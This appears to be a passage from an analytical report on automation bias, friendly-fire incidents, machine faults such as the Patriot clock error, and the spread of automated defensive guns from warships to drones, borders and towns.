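When the computer instead recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Experience doesn't seem to fully prevent this. In a related 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire in a simulator. Nearly all shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. The Vincennes operators who reported a descending aircraft may have made a similar error.

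Training may help if there is enough of it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, not trained operators, but if the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on a new system could make a crew more trusting.

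People also tend to miss more as a watch goes on. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines. He had servicemen watch a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and press a key whenever it jumped a double step. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. The jumps came about a dozen times every half-hour, whereas a real air defence system might make a mistaken classification only once in months, which may make it harder to catch. But crews rotate and talk to each other, so Mackworth's percentages can't be applied directly to a warship.

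### Who could have caught each mistake

Most of the cases involved more than one failure, so the table lists only the main one for each. It leaves out Kuwait because the cause is unknown.

| Case | What the system had | What people did | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Correct height, speed and civilian code | Reported a descending fighter and fired | Misread correct data |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Classified a jet as a missile | Accepted it and fired | Accepted a wrong proposal |
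| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Reported a missile that did not exist | Made the launchers ready, reportedly in automatic mode | Accepted a wrong report |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Correct height and speed, wrong bearing | Fired without reaching the command centre | Lacked information, and ignored some they had |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Tracks with no identity, IFF faulty | Assumed they were missiles and fired | Lacked information, and did not know it |

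Removing the human operator would not have saved the Tornado, because the software had already classified it as a missile. A second operator at the same console would not have helped much either. It would have been most useful to add someone who knew where the British jets were and could speak to the battery within a minute. Waiting would also have been risky, but Iraq was not known to have many anti-radiation missiles, and the settings could have reflected that.

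The Vincennes is the best case for giving the machine a larger role, though not for letting it fire. A computer that holds an aircraft's height can catch operators' mistakes by comparing that height with what they say, and warn the captain that an aircraft they report as descending is climbing. It doesn't need to judge who is hostile to do this, so it wouldn't be at risk of shooting down an airliner by itself.

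The operator who shot down Flight 752 needed a working link to someone who knew the departures from Tehran. The rules required him to get approval before firing, but he broke them under pressure. A lock that required a code from the command centre to fire would have saved the airliner, but it would also have left the unit defenceless whenever communications failed. Iran could have avoided this choice by closing the airspace for a few hours.

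In the Gettysburg case, there were plenty of people on both the cruiser and the carrier. If four people each have an even chance of noticing a mistake, and they judge independently, the chance that all four miss it is one in 16. If all four rely on the same faulty equipment, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance may stay close to one in two. More people add protection only if they have different information, as the staff lawyer on the carrier did, and if someone acts on what they say.

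Automatic mode would probably not have helped either. The machine had not identified the two jets as friendly, so whether it fired would have depended on its rules for unknown aircraft. The simplest remedy is to have the outgoing team report, at every change of watch, which identification systems are down. A standing rule could also require the crew, once IFF fails, to treat an unknown contact as possibly friendly until another source rules that out, unless the contact is about to hit the ship.

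### The shots that nobody fired

All these cases are biased towards wrongful shootdowns, which are easier to discover than correct decisions to hold fire. A wrongful shootdown leaves wreckage and bereaved relatives, and usually leads to an inquiry. If a crew rightly holds fire, the pilot may never learn that the aircraft was a possible target. The operator may never learn that the decision was right, since a track that disappears from the screen could have been a friendly aircraft, an enemy that turned away or a radar fault.

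A public record of mistaken engagements doesn't show how many mistakes crews caught. Suppose one air defence system makes five wrong proposals in a war and its crews accept all five, while another makes 100 and its crews stop 95. Both records would show five mistaken engagements, even though human supervision prevented 95 shootings in the second case and none in the first. Similarly, Patriot's two shootdowns in 2003 can't show how many other misclassified jets its crews let go.

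Cases of held fire occasionally become public because of a disaster or a dispute. The captain of the Sides thought the Iranian airliner was harmless, but we know this only because the Vincennes shot it down. The third jet that the Gettysburg targeted appears in the investigation because of the other two, and Task & Purpose notes that Central Command's first statement had mentioned only the jet that was lost. The published findings don't make clear why the crew held fire on the third jet. Someone may have recognised the mistake, or the crew may have had no time to launch again.

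The best-known example involves a warning system rather than a defensive weapon. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signaled that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. The Soviet Union kept the incident secret, and it became widely known only in the 1990s, after the country had collapsed.

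Armed forces have ordinary reasons to keep such episodes quiet. An enemy could learn from a record of near misses how often the system is wrong and what causes its errors, and the record would embarrass the manufacturer and the unit. Operators who report their own near misses also risk punishment. Civil aviation partly solved this by letting pilots and controllers report errors in confidence, through a system that NASA runs for the American authorities. A military version could stay classified and still be useful if it recorded each time a person refused the system's proposal to fire, and what the object turned out to be. The register of failures and near misses in the Senate committee's draft defence bill might be a start, but only if it included refusals where nothing went wrong.

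Cases where a crew wrongly held fire, as on the Stark, are easier to count because something hits the ship. The record therefore includes both kinds of human failure but leaves out most of the successes, which makes crews look worse than they are. It probably favors the machines less than one might think, since many of their correct detections also end without a shot and go unreported.

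## How often do the machines themselves get it wrong?

Sensors, software and gears can fail even when the crew does nothing wrong. Early accounts blamed the machine for three well-known accidents, in 1991, 1996 and 2007. Later findings attributed one of them to human error, and the 1991 accident is the only one in which the gun is known to have been in automatic mode.

### Three guns that hit the wrong thing

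On 25 February 1991 the US battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces near Kuwait, with the frigate Jarrett two or three miles away. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to draw missiles away. The Jarrett's Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, fired a burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the Missouri. One went through a thin bulkhead and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

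GulfLINK's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, a Pentagon account, places the Jarrett's burst of gunfire during an Iraqi missile attack. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, that attack came before dawn, and the Jarrett held its fire because the missile was out of range. The War Zone places the burst in the afternoon, after a British destroyer mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile launch. If that account is right, a person raised the false alarm, and the gun then detected a target and fired.

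The cause is also unclear, because GulfLINK says only that the gun "malfunctioned". A Phalanx is supposed to ignore objects outside a set range of speeds, and chaff soon slows to the speed of the wind. If the gun fired at a drifting cloud, its speed filter probably failed. If the chaff was still moving fast towards the Jarrett, the gun may have followed its rules, in which case the mistake was leaving it in automatic mode near a ship that was launching chaff. None of the rules that NavWeaps lists for the gun takes account of what is behind the target, and here a battleship was behind it.

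In the 1996 accident, an American A-6 Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise west of Hawaii when the destroyer's Phalanx shot down the aircraft. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that a Japanese navy official at first suspected a mechanical problem. Four months later, the newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that Japan's official investigation blamed two officers. The gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain had not noticed the mistake.

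National Security Journal reports that a review board found the gun was in manual control. That is consistent with an officer ordering it to fire, but the article is weak evidence because it also seems to mix in a detail, the chaff, from the Missouri accident.

The gun tracked the wrong object, the aircraft instead of the target. But the aircraft came first, and the officer had to wait for it to get clear. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots, or 175 m/s. American officials said that the target was about 2.5 miles behind it, so the wait would have been about 23 seconds. A Japanese official said that the cable was only 100 metres long, in which case the target would have followed about half a second behind the aircraft, and no officer could have timed the order safely.

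The deadliest of the three accidents happened at the Lohatla training ground in South Africa on 12 October 2007. A battery was firing eight Oerlikon 35 mm anti-aircraft guns, lined up 20 metres apart, at targets on the ground. According to the defence minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the gun at the right-hand end jammed and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

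The guns have an electric mode, in which a computer keeps the barrels within set boundaries. That day the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps it in position, so the computer had not chosen a target. The crew was already firing when the gun turned.

Accounts of the burst differ. In Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), the minister says that one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds in an eighth of a second. That can't be right, because it would be at least 7,200 rounds a minute, well above the rate of a six-barrelled Phalanx. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives a more plausible eight shells in two seconds.

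Several explanations circulated before the inquiry finished. ITWeb reported that the defence force was looking into a software fault. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), Jim O'Halloran of Jane's, a defence publisher, suggested that a jammed shell had exploded and set off other ammunition, which spun the turret.

Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the board of inquiry instead found that a part had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. The army inspected its 48 guns of this type and found sheared pins in ten. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

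The board and the police cleared both the software and the people involved. Richard Young, who runs a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence. He believed nobody had fitted the end-stops, which limit how far the gun can turn and cut its power if it goes too far. Both explanations could be true, because a broken part could have started the gun turning and a missing end-stop could have let it continue.

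### The missed threat at Dhahran

A defence can also fail by not firing. On the day of the Missouri accident, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery nearby was operating but did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the computer handled time.

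After detecting a possible Scud, Patriot processed only the radar echoes from inside its gate, the search window around the missile's predicted position. It calculated that position from the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. Patriot's computer cut it off after 24 binary digits, which made each tenth of a second too short by about a ten-millionth of a second.

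After an hour, the clock had counted 36,000 tenths of a second and was off by 0.0034 seconds. After 100 hours, it was off by 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far this error moved the gate.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These shifts assume a missile flying at 2 km a second. At 3,750 mph, the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. Either shift is far too large for the system to track the missile. In data from Israel, the shift was 20% of the gate after eight hours. The system lost its target at 50%, which it would reach after about 20 hours. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

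The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained later in 1992 that the errors did not cancel out because programmers had already improved the conversion in some parts of the code but not in others. An error of one part in a million should hardly matter if it affects every time in the calculation equally, because the gate depends on the interval between two times.

The choice of mode made no difference because the computer discarded everything outside the gate, leaving no target to fire at in automatic mode or to show an operator in semi-automatic mode.

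The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, and released corrected software on the 16th. On the 21st it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the gate. It didn't specify how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for that many hours. The designers had expected Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in each place. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack.

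A battery with a correct clock would have had a target to fire at, but it might still have missed, given Patriot's disputed record in that war.

### When real threats are rare

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if nearly everything it classifies is harmless. Suppose one correctly labels 99% of hostile tracks and 99% of harmless tracks. The table shows its results for 100,000 tracks.

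| Share of tracks that are hostile | Real threats flagged | Harmless objects flagged | Share of alarms that are real | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% | 100 |
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% | 500 |

If one track in 1,000 is hostile, a weapon that fired at every alarm would fire at ten harmless objects for each real threat. Firing would be worthwhile only if letting a threat through were more than ten times as bad as shooting down something harmless. If half the tracks are hostile, holding fire after an alarm would make sense only if shooting down something harmless were 99 times as bad as letting a threat through.

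The right mode for a weapon therefore depends on what else is in the sky. A ship under missile attack in open water can reasonably use automatic mode with a classifier that would be unacceptable beside an airport. At a base with 1,000 tracks a day, one of them hostile, the same classifier would raise about ten false alarms daily, and someone would have to check each one before the weapon could fire.

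A check helps a great deal if it uses different information. Suppose the first alarm leaves a 9% chance that the object is hostile. If an independent source that is also right 99% of the time agrees, the chance rises to 91%. A camera or a phone call to air traffic control might provide such a check, but rereading the same radar data would not.

Better classification would also help, but it would have to improve a lot. If one track in 1,000 is hostile, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless track in 100,000 for 99% of alarms to be real. Stricter rules for raising an alarm would reduce false alarms but miss more threats.

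Crews can't look up what share of tracks are hostile, and that share can change within minutes. Patriot's settings in 2003, for example, suited a much heavier missile attack than the one that came. The most dangerous time may be just after an attack, when a crew still expects missiles but the next tracks are aircraft returning to base. The Gettysburg's crew faced this situation.

### What tests can show

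Suppose a weapon fires 60 times in tests without a fault. If its true fault rate were 5%, it would have a 4.6% chance of passing all 60. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%, but they can't rule out 3% or 4%. If one of the 60 firings has a fault, the upper limit rises to almost 8%.

If a weapon shows no faults in testing, its true fault rate could still be as high as roughly three divided by the number of firings, at 95% confidence. Testers therefore need about 300 firings without a fault to rule out a fault rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one in 1,000. Few programmes could afford that many interceptors, which can cost millions of dollars each.

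False alarms are easier to test because nobody has to fire anything. Engineers can leave the sensors and software running near an airport, with the weapon unloaded, and count how often it would have fired. Showing a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless tracks without an error, or 300 days at 1,000 flights a day. Airliners follow much the same routes every day, so the result would be weaker evidence of how the system would treat a damaged helicopter or a lost private pilot than the number of tracks suggests.

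All these limits also assume that the tests resemble real use. Lekota told parliament that the eight guns at Lohatla had each fired 500 to 800 rounds two days before the accident. That is at least 4,000 rounds with no sign of the fault. Taking the guns apart revealed the sheared pins. At Dhahran, any number of one-hour tests would have missed a fault that took 20 hours to become serious. The Army ran an endurance test only afterwards.

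Simulations can cover far more cases than live tests, including attacks too dangerous to stage, but their results depend on the accuracy of their assumptions. While investigating the Dhahran failure, GAO staff took part in a simulation at the Army's Patriot test facility and intercepted Scuds. A later GAO report on military software found that testers sometimes used inaccurate models or never tested the parts of a system working together.

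Software also changes after testing. The Army modified Patriot's six times between August 1990 and February 1991. Successful test firings with an old version don't prove that a new one works, so engineers repeat the old tests on each version and try to show that the change can't affect anything else. Patriot's clock shows how the second step can go wrong. Programmers corrected the time conversion in only some places, so errors that had cancelled each other no longer did.

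Errors are harder to trace in learned classifiers, because nobody writes down their rules. ARI argues that older systems such as Aegis and Patriot fail in ways that engineers can trace, whereas a learned classifier can be wrong with high confidence when the input is unlike its training data. ARI's example is a program trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do worse on images of Russia or Germany. The Patriot failure at Dhahran fits the argument about older systems. The Army used Israeli data to confirm the loss of accuracy and released a correction to the time calculation within five days, but the correction reached the battery too late.

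Retraining a classifier to recognise a new kind of drone can also change its answers on old ones. Developers can check for this by running every new version on the same library of recordings. A computer can get through 3,000 recordings quickly, so this is a much bigger test than any live trial. But if developers keep choosing whichever version scores best on that library, they may choose one that does well on the recordings and worse on real drones.

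### Faster reviews for counter-drone weapons

Before an American counter-drone weapon reaches its operators, it needs a safety review, a legal review, permission to connect to military networks and often permission to use radio frequencies. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up these reviews and permissions, which are separate from the senior approvals that Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous weapons.

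Under the main changes reported by ExecutiveGov, the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should finish a weapon's legal review within ten days of receiving the information they need. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or conditional approvals while the remaining paperwork continues. They must treat delay itself as a risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

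The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the memorandum does not authorise "compromises to public or Service member safety". The memorandum also leaves the rules for using these weapons unchanged. The November memo on the "risk of inaction" is a corrected version of that memorandum, and the correction mostly changed which lawyers handle the completed reviews, according to Vincent.

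One argument for speed is the number of drones. Breaking Defense (2026) reports 230 drone incursions over American military bases in the year to September 2024 and about 420 in the following year. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. In January, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) raised concerns about the defences of American bases. In Vincent's *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026), a spokesperson says the task force won't accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

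Some of the old delay was probably unnecessary. If the Army has tested a gun thoroughly, the Marines learn little by repeating the same tests for the same purpose. Sharing results could also expose faults sooner. South Africa might have found its sheared pins before the accident if it had known about the failure abroad. A slow correction can also be deadly, as it was at Dhahran, although the Army blamed that delay on wartime transport, not on its reviews.

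The main danger is mistaking a new use for the same use. A gun that is safe at a desert outpost can produce mostly false alarms beside an airport, even with identical hardware and software, because a much smaller share of the tracks there are hostile. The memorandum allows a new safety review when a material change creates a new risk, but someone has to recognise that such a change has happened. In 1991 the Army did not realise that keeping a Patriot battery running in one place for days was a material change.

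The memorandum also puts more pressure on officials who refuse than on those who approve, because officials must explain a refusal in writing and ExecutiveGov lists no similar duty for approvals. An interim approval can last longer than intended once a base depends on the weapon. The ten-day limit for lawyers seems less worrying, since it starts only when they have the necessary information. It will matter more whether they insist on seeing error rates measured in conditions like those at the planned site.

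Other parts of the government are trying to add safeguards. The task force adopted standard guidelines for testing counter-drone equipment in March 2026. In April, the Pentagon's inspector general began checking whether the services follow the task force's policy on testing, buying and using this equipment (DoW Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401*, 2026). *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports a November agreement between federal agencies.

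ARI proposes that Congress require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system. The developer would have to demonstrate robustness and human oversight, among other things. A standard document called a model card would list the tests, the training data, the known ways the system fails and the uses it suits. ARI wants certification this early because the important design choices are hard to change once a weapon is in service.

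Certification would make it harder to hide a weakness like the one in Patriot's clock, but only if someone had already found it. It would also need renewing whenever the developer retrained the classifier, and supporters of faster fielding would probably object to that. A model card would be most useful if it gave the number of trials and the conditions along with the score, since "no errors" means little without them.

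Demands for outside certification go back to at least 2007. Sowetan (2007) reported that after the Lohatla accident, a soldiers' union asked the defence force to withdraw all similar guns until independent ballistics experts had certified them. The board of inquiry partly met this demand by recommending that the gun be redesigned and tested again before the army accepted it back.

### Why nobody can calculate an overall error rate

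An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, and armed forces publish neither in full. They don't say how many hours their weapons spend in automatic mode or how many harmless tracks the software correctly ignores. The Jarrett's burst in 1991 is one known error by a Phalanx in automatic mode. The rate based on that error could be one in 10,000 hours or one in a million, depending on how long Phalanxes had spent in that mode by then.

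Even if the operating hours were known, a single accident would be too few to estimate the accident rate precisely. One accident is statistically compatible with a true average of between about one-fortieth of an accident and five and a half accidents over the same period, a range of more than 200 to one.

The count of errors is also incomplete because governments disclose some accidents only in part. The South African board's report was complete but unpublished in January 2008, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). The defence minister announced its main findings later that month. An opposition party was still asking for the report under his successor, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*. She said the matter was so sensitive that the head of the defence force would tell her the findings in person if she asked.

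Investigators also disagree about which errors to attribute to the machine. The explanation for the Yugiri accident changed from a suspected mechanical fault to human error in four months, and the Jarrett's gun may have malfunctioned or done what its settings allowed. A total count of errors would also have to combine a burst fired at chaff, a broken pin and a missed Scud, which have different causes and need different remedies.

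In some cases, no one recorded the data. The Patriots of 1991 had no built-in recorder, and American commanders refused to use portable ones because they feared a recorder might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did connect recorders to their Patriots, and the data revealed the shifting gate.

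## Does "defensive" mark a limit that holds?

Many governments, and even some campaigners against autonomous weapons, now accept that a ship may fire automatically at an incoming missile. The missile has nobody on board, few harmless things move like it, bystanders are rare on the open sea, and the crew may have only seconds to respond. Armed forces now use similar technology against drones over towns, against people on foot, and to protect attacking troops. They call all these uses defensive, but each lacks some of the conditions that made automatic fire from a ship acceptable.

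### Guns against drones over towns

Ukraine developed the Sky Sentinel turret to protect its cities from Russian attack drones such as the Shahed-136. Radar gives the first warning, and software then aims a heavy machine gun. Accounts differ on what the operator does. In Militarnyi's *Sky Sentinel*, the developers say that soldiers only position the turret and feed it radar data, and that it then detects, tracks, aims and fires "all on its own". dev.ua also reports that the turret needs no operator between detection and destruction. But ITC.ua reports that a person must authorise each shot, to reduce the risk of error. Perhaps the developers were describing what the turret can do, while ITC.ua was describing how crews use it. Bode and Watts warned that manufacturers tend to emphasise autonomy to customers.

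A newer Ukrainian turret divides the work between software and operator more clearly. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* (2026), more than ten units were using it at the front in May 2026. The software finds a drone, tracks it, calculates its path and aims the gun, and the operator confirms the shot by pressing one button. Jamming can't stop drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, but the turret can shoot them down. False alarms are more serious with a gun than with a jammer, because firing at a bird by mistake might do harm and jamming wouldn't.

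American forces have not publicly gone as far. The Marine Corps fired its vehicle-mounted system, MADIS, at a drone during an exercise in the Philippines in April 2025. Defense One reports that the system can track threats much faster than a person can, and that an upgrade to make it more autonomous includes a small drone that attacks the incoming one. Defense One doesn't say who gives the order to fire, so "more autonomous" may not mean automatic fire. In April 2026, the U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) recommended that the Army adopt cheap, automated air defences like Ukraine's, while acknowledging that the Ukrainian turret has a short range and works less well in bad weather.

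The main attraction of these guns is their price. A Sky Sentinel costs about $150,000. *Sky Sentinel Fundraiser Completed* (2026), from the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform UNITED24, reports that donors had paid for 22 by February. The developers told Kyiv Post that 10 to 30 turrets could protect a city. With a range of 1.5 km, each turret covers about 7 square kilometres, so 30 would cover at most 210 square kilometres, roughly a quarter of Kyiv. That number of turrets therefore makes more sense for a small city, or for guarding power stations and other likely targets.

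Speed is a weaker reason for automatic fire here than at sea. A Shahed flying at 50 m/s takes 30 seconds to cross the gun's range, long enough for an operator to approve a shot. A target flying at 800 km/h, the highest speed the developers claim the gun can handle, crosses that range in about seven seconds. Automatic fire would help more against targets that fast, or against many drones at once.

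In a town, there are also people below the line of fire. Heavy machine gun bullets can travel more than 6 km, and ordinary ones don't destroy themselves in the air as the land-based Phalanx's do. If a burst misses over a city, the bullets will come down somewhere in it, whether a person or a computer gave the order. That may still be better than letting a drone with a large warhead hit a block of flats, but it means that each false alarm puts people on the ground at risk.

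Ukraine's experience may not apply elsewhere. The country closed its airspace to civilian flights when Russia invaded in February 2022, so an unknown object heading for Kyiv at night is much more likely to be hostile than one near an American base beside a busy airport. dev.ua reports that the Sky Sentinel turret can tell a drone from a bird, but gives no error rate. Even a good record in Ukraine wouldn't show that the turret could tell a drone from a light aircraft, because it has encountered so few light aircraft there.

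### Sentry guns in Korea

People on foot are much slower than any drone, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s takes nearly nine minutes to cover 800 metres, the reported firing range of South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun. The gun was built mainly because of a shortage of soldiers. The Register (2007) explains that South Korea guards the whole length of the demilitarised zone between it and the North, and that its falling birth rate would leave it with fewer conscripts to do so.

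*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes a gun with three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that can pick out people up to two miles away by day and one mile at night. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to provide killer-robots to watch Korean DMZ* gives the gun's colour camera a range of only 500 metres. The gun can reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender. But Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that sentry guns recognise people mainly by their heat and movement, so they can't tell a civilian from a soldier.

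It is unclear whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. In 2007 the head of Samsung's development team said that a human, not the robot, "should" make the ultimate decision to shoot. Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot could make it. The inference is weak, because an engineer might say the same about a gun that always needs an operator. He also cites claims that the gun had an automatic mode, from a report for the US Navy's research office and from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Samsung denied this and said that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button. Velez-Green accepts that the question is open, but adds that after so much bad publicity neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to such a mode.

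The sources also disagree about where the gun was used. Velez-Green cites reports of several in operation at the DMZ. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that South Korea never deployed any there, because the 1953 armistice forbids it, but that its army tried the gun in Iraq and Afghanistan. They report that each gun needed at least two people, an operator and a commander, and that the army had retired it by 2017.

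The Super aEgis II has an automatic mode. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists its detection range for people as 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* says it can fire at people by itself up to 3 km away, but this seems to confuse its detection range with its firing range. The gun can reportedly sense explosives under a person's outer clothing, and by 2017 its maker, DODAAM, was said to be working on software to recognise uniforms. Neither feature would identify a soldier trying to surrender.

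Qatar and the United Arab Emirates reportedly use the Super aEgis II to guard air bases and other important sites. Its maker, DODAAM, said every customer had chosen to keep a person in the loop, but StrategyPage (2020) reports that the company can change most safety features at a customer's request to allow automatic fire. People have strayed into the guarded areas a few times, and StrategyPage could not establish whether the gun had ever shot anyone in automatic mode. Human control therefore depends on each customer's choice, which outsiders have no way to check.

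Velez-Green argues that keeping a person on the loop would still defend the border better than keeping a person in the loop. Waves of attackers at several places could overwhelm the operators, and a sniper might escape in the moment it takes to approve a shot. These are reasonable arguments for switching the gun to automatic mode during an assault, but they don't justify leaving it in that mode for years of uneasy peace, when someone approaching might be a defector.

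To avoid shooting innocent people, Velez-Green would use automatic sentry guns only where civilians can't go. He considers the DMZ so heavily fortified that anyone within range is presumably a combatant, and he writes that Samsung programmed its gun on that assumption. On the border between the United States and Mexico, where few people who cross are a military threat, he thinks an automatic gun would do more harm than good. By that test, the case for a sentry gun depends on who is likely to come within range, even if its purpose is defensive.

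### Israel's border guns

Israel put remote-controlled machine guns along its border with Gaza in a system called See-Shoot, or Roeh-Yoreh in Hebrew. Opall-Rome (2007), in *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border*, wrote that the army was creating "automated kill zones", but that operators pushed a button to fire after someone had verified and authorised the target. A Wired article reposted on Norman Finkelstein's website reports that the ultimate aim was a "closed-loop" system with no human intervention, and that a commanding officer would have to approve each shot only until senior officers trusted the sensors and the young operators had enough training. The army therefore seems to have regarded this approval as a temporary precaution.

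No public evidence shows that it has since dropped the requirement. A reporter for Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) visited the room from which soldiers controlled a camera and a machine gun a couple of miles away. Each soldier watched three screens, each showing five views. When someone came too close to the fence, the soldier marked the spot by hand, which set off a siren and sent the location to commanders or troops in the field.

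Both farmers and militants approached the Gaza border fence, and movement alone wasn't enough to tell them apart. The soldiers in the observation room saw farmers with donkeys, and Palestinians complained that the restricted zone cut them off from valuable farmland. Militants sometimes planted bombs by the fence. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* quotes a senior Israeli official who justified the system by saying that "nobody has any business approaching our border fence". If that were true, anyone approaching would be suspect, as Velez-Green assumes of the DMZ.

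The guns have also moved away from the border. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), an Associated Press report, describes turrets above the Al Arub refugee camp and in the city of Hebron that fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at protesters. Smart Shooter, the maker, says a person always chooses the target and the ammunition. The software then tracks the target and fires only after adjusting for distance, wind and speed. The army says this makes stray shots less likely. Residents say the turrets fire without warning, and the Israeli rights group B'Tselem says even sponge-tipped bullets can kill.

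Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says* (undated, apparently 2024) cites Israeli Army Radio on a plan to install dozens of the lethal See-Shoot guns at settlement entrances and other points in the West Bank. By June 2026 there were 23 cranes carrying machine guns and surveillance equipment inside Gaza, according to Gaza's Government Media Office. A man interviewed in The National's *Israeli surveillance cranes mounted with machineguns add to psychological pressure in Gaza* (2026) lives well away from the front but no longer lets his family use two rooms that face the cranes, because bullets have hit the walls.

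The same article describes the death of Khalil Al Masri, who was shot at a coffee shop in central Gaza City on 13 June. Local investigators told his family that the bullet most likely came from a crane, because they found no drone overhead and no other source of fire nearby. They reached this conclusion by elimination, without the bullet or the gun's records, and the Israeli army has not commented. An Israeli researcher told The National that the army needs the cranes' height to see over demolished buildings and stop Hamas from rearming. Carroll (2026), in *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans*, calls the guns remotely operated and cites rights groups' reports of other shootings.

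None of these accounts describes a gun that fires at people by itself. Their use spread from a border fence to protests, settlements and a crowded city while soldiers still decided when to fire. Requiring a person to approve each shot would not have prevented this, because it doesn't restrict where an army may put a gun or whom it may shoot.

### What 7 October showed about reliance

Early in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Hamas disabled many of the remote-controlled guns, cameras and communications on the Gaza border. The Israeli army's inquiry, published in February 2025, concluded that the barrier had created a false sense of security, which led to fewer troops along the border. According to Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, commands had planned for an infiltration by about 70 attackers at worst. Around 5,000 came and killed more than 1,160 people.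 The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists overreliance on technological surveillance among the inquiry's findings, along with failures of intelligence and planning.

In *The October 7 Hamas attack*, Carchidi (2023) argues that the attack reflected a failure of human strategy rather than technology. He found no sign that the sensors or Iron Dome had stopped working as designed. Hamas had worked out what these systems could not do and planned around it, and the army had kept too few people nearby to respond. He wrote only two weeks after the attack, but the inquiry's later findings largely support him.

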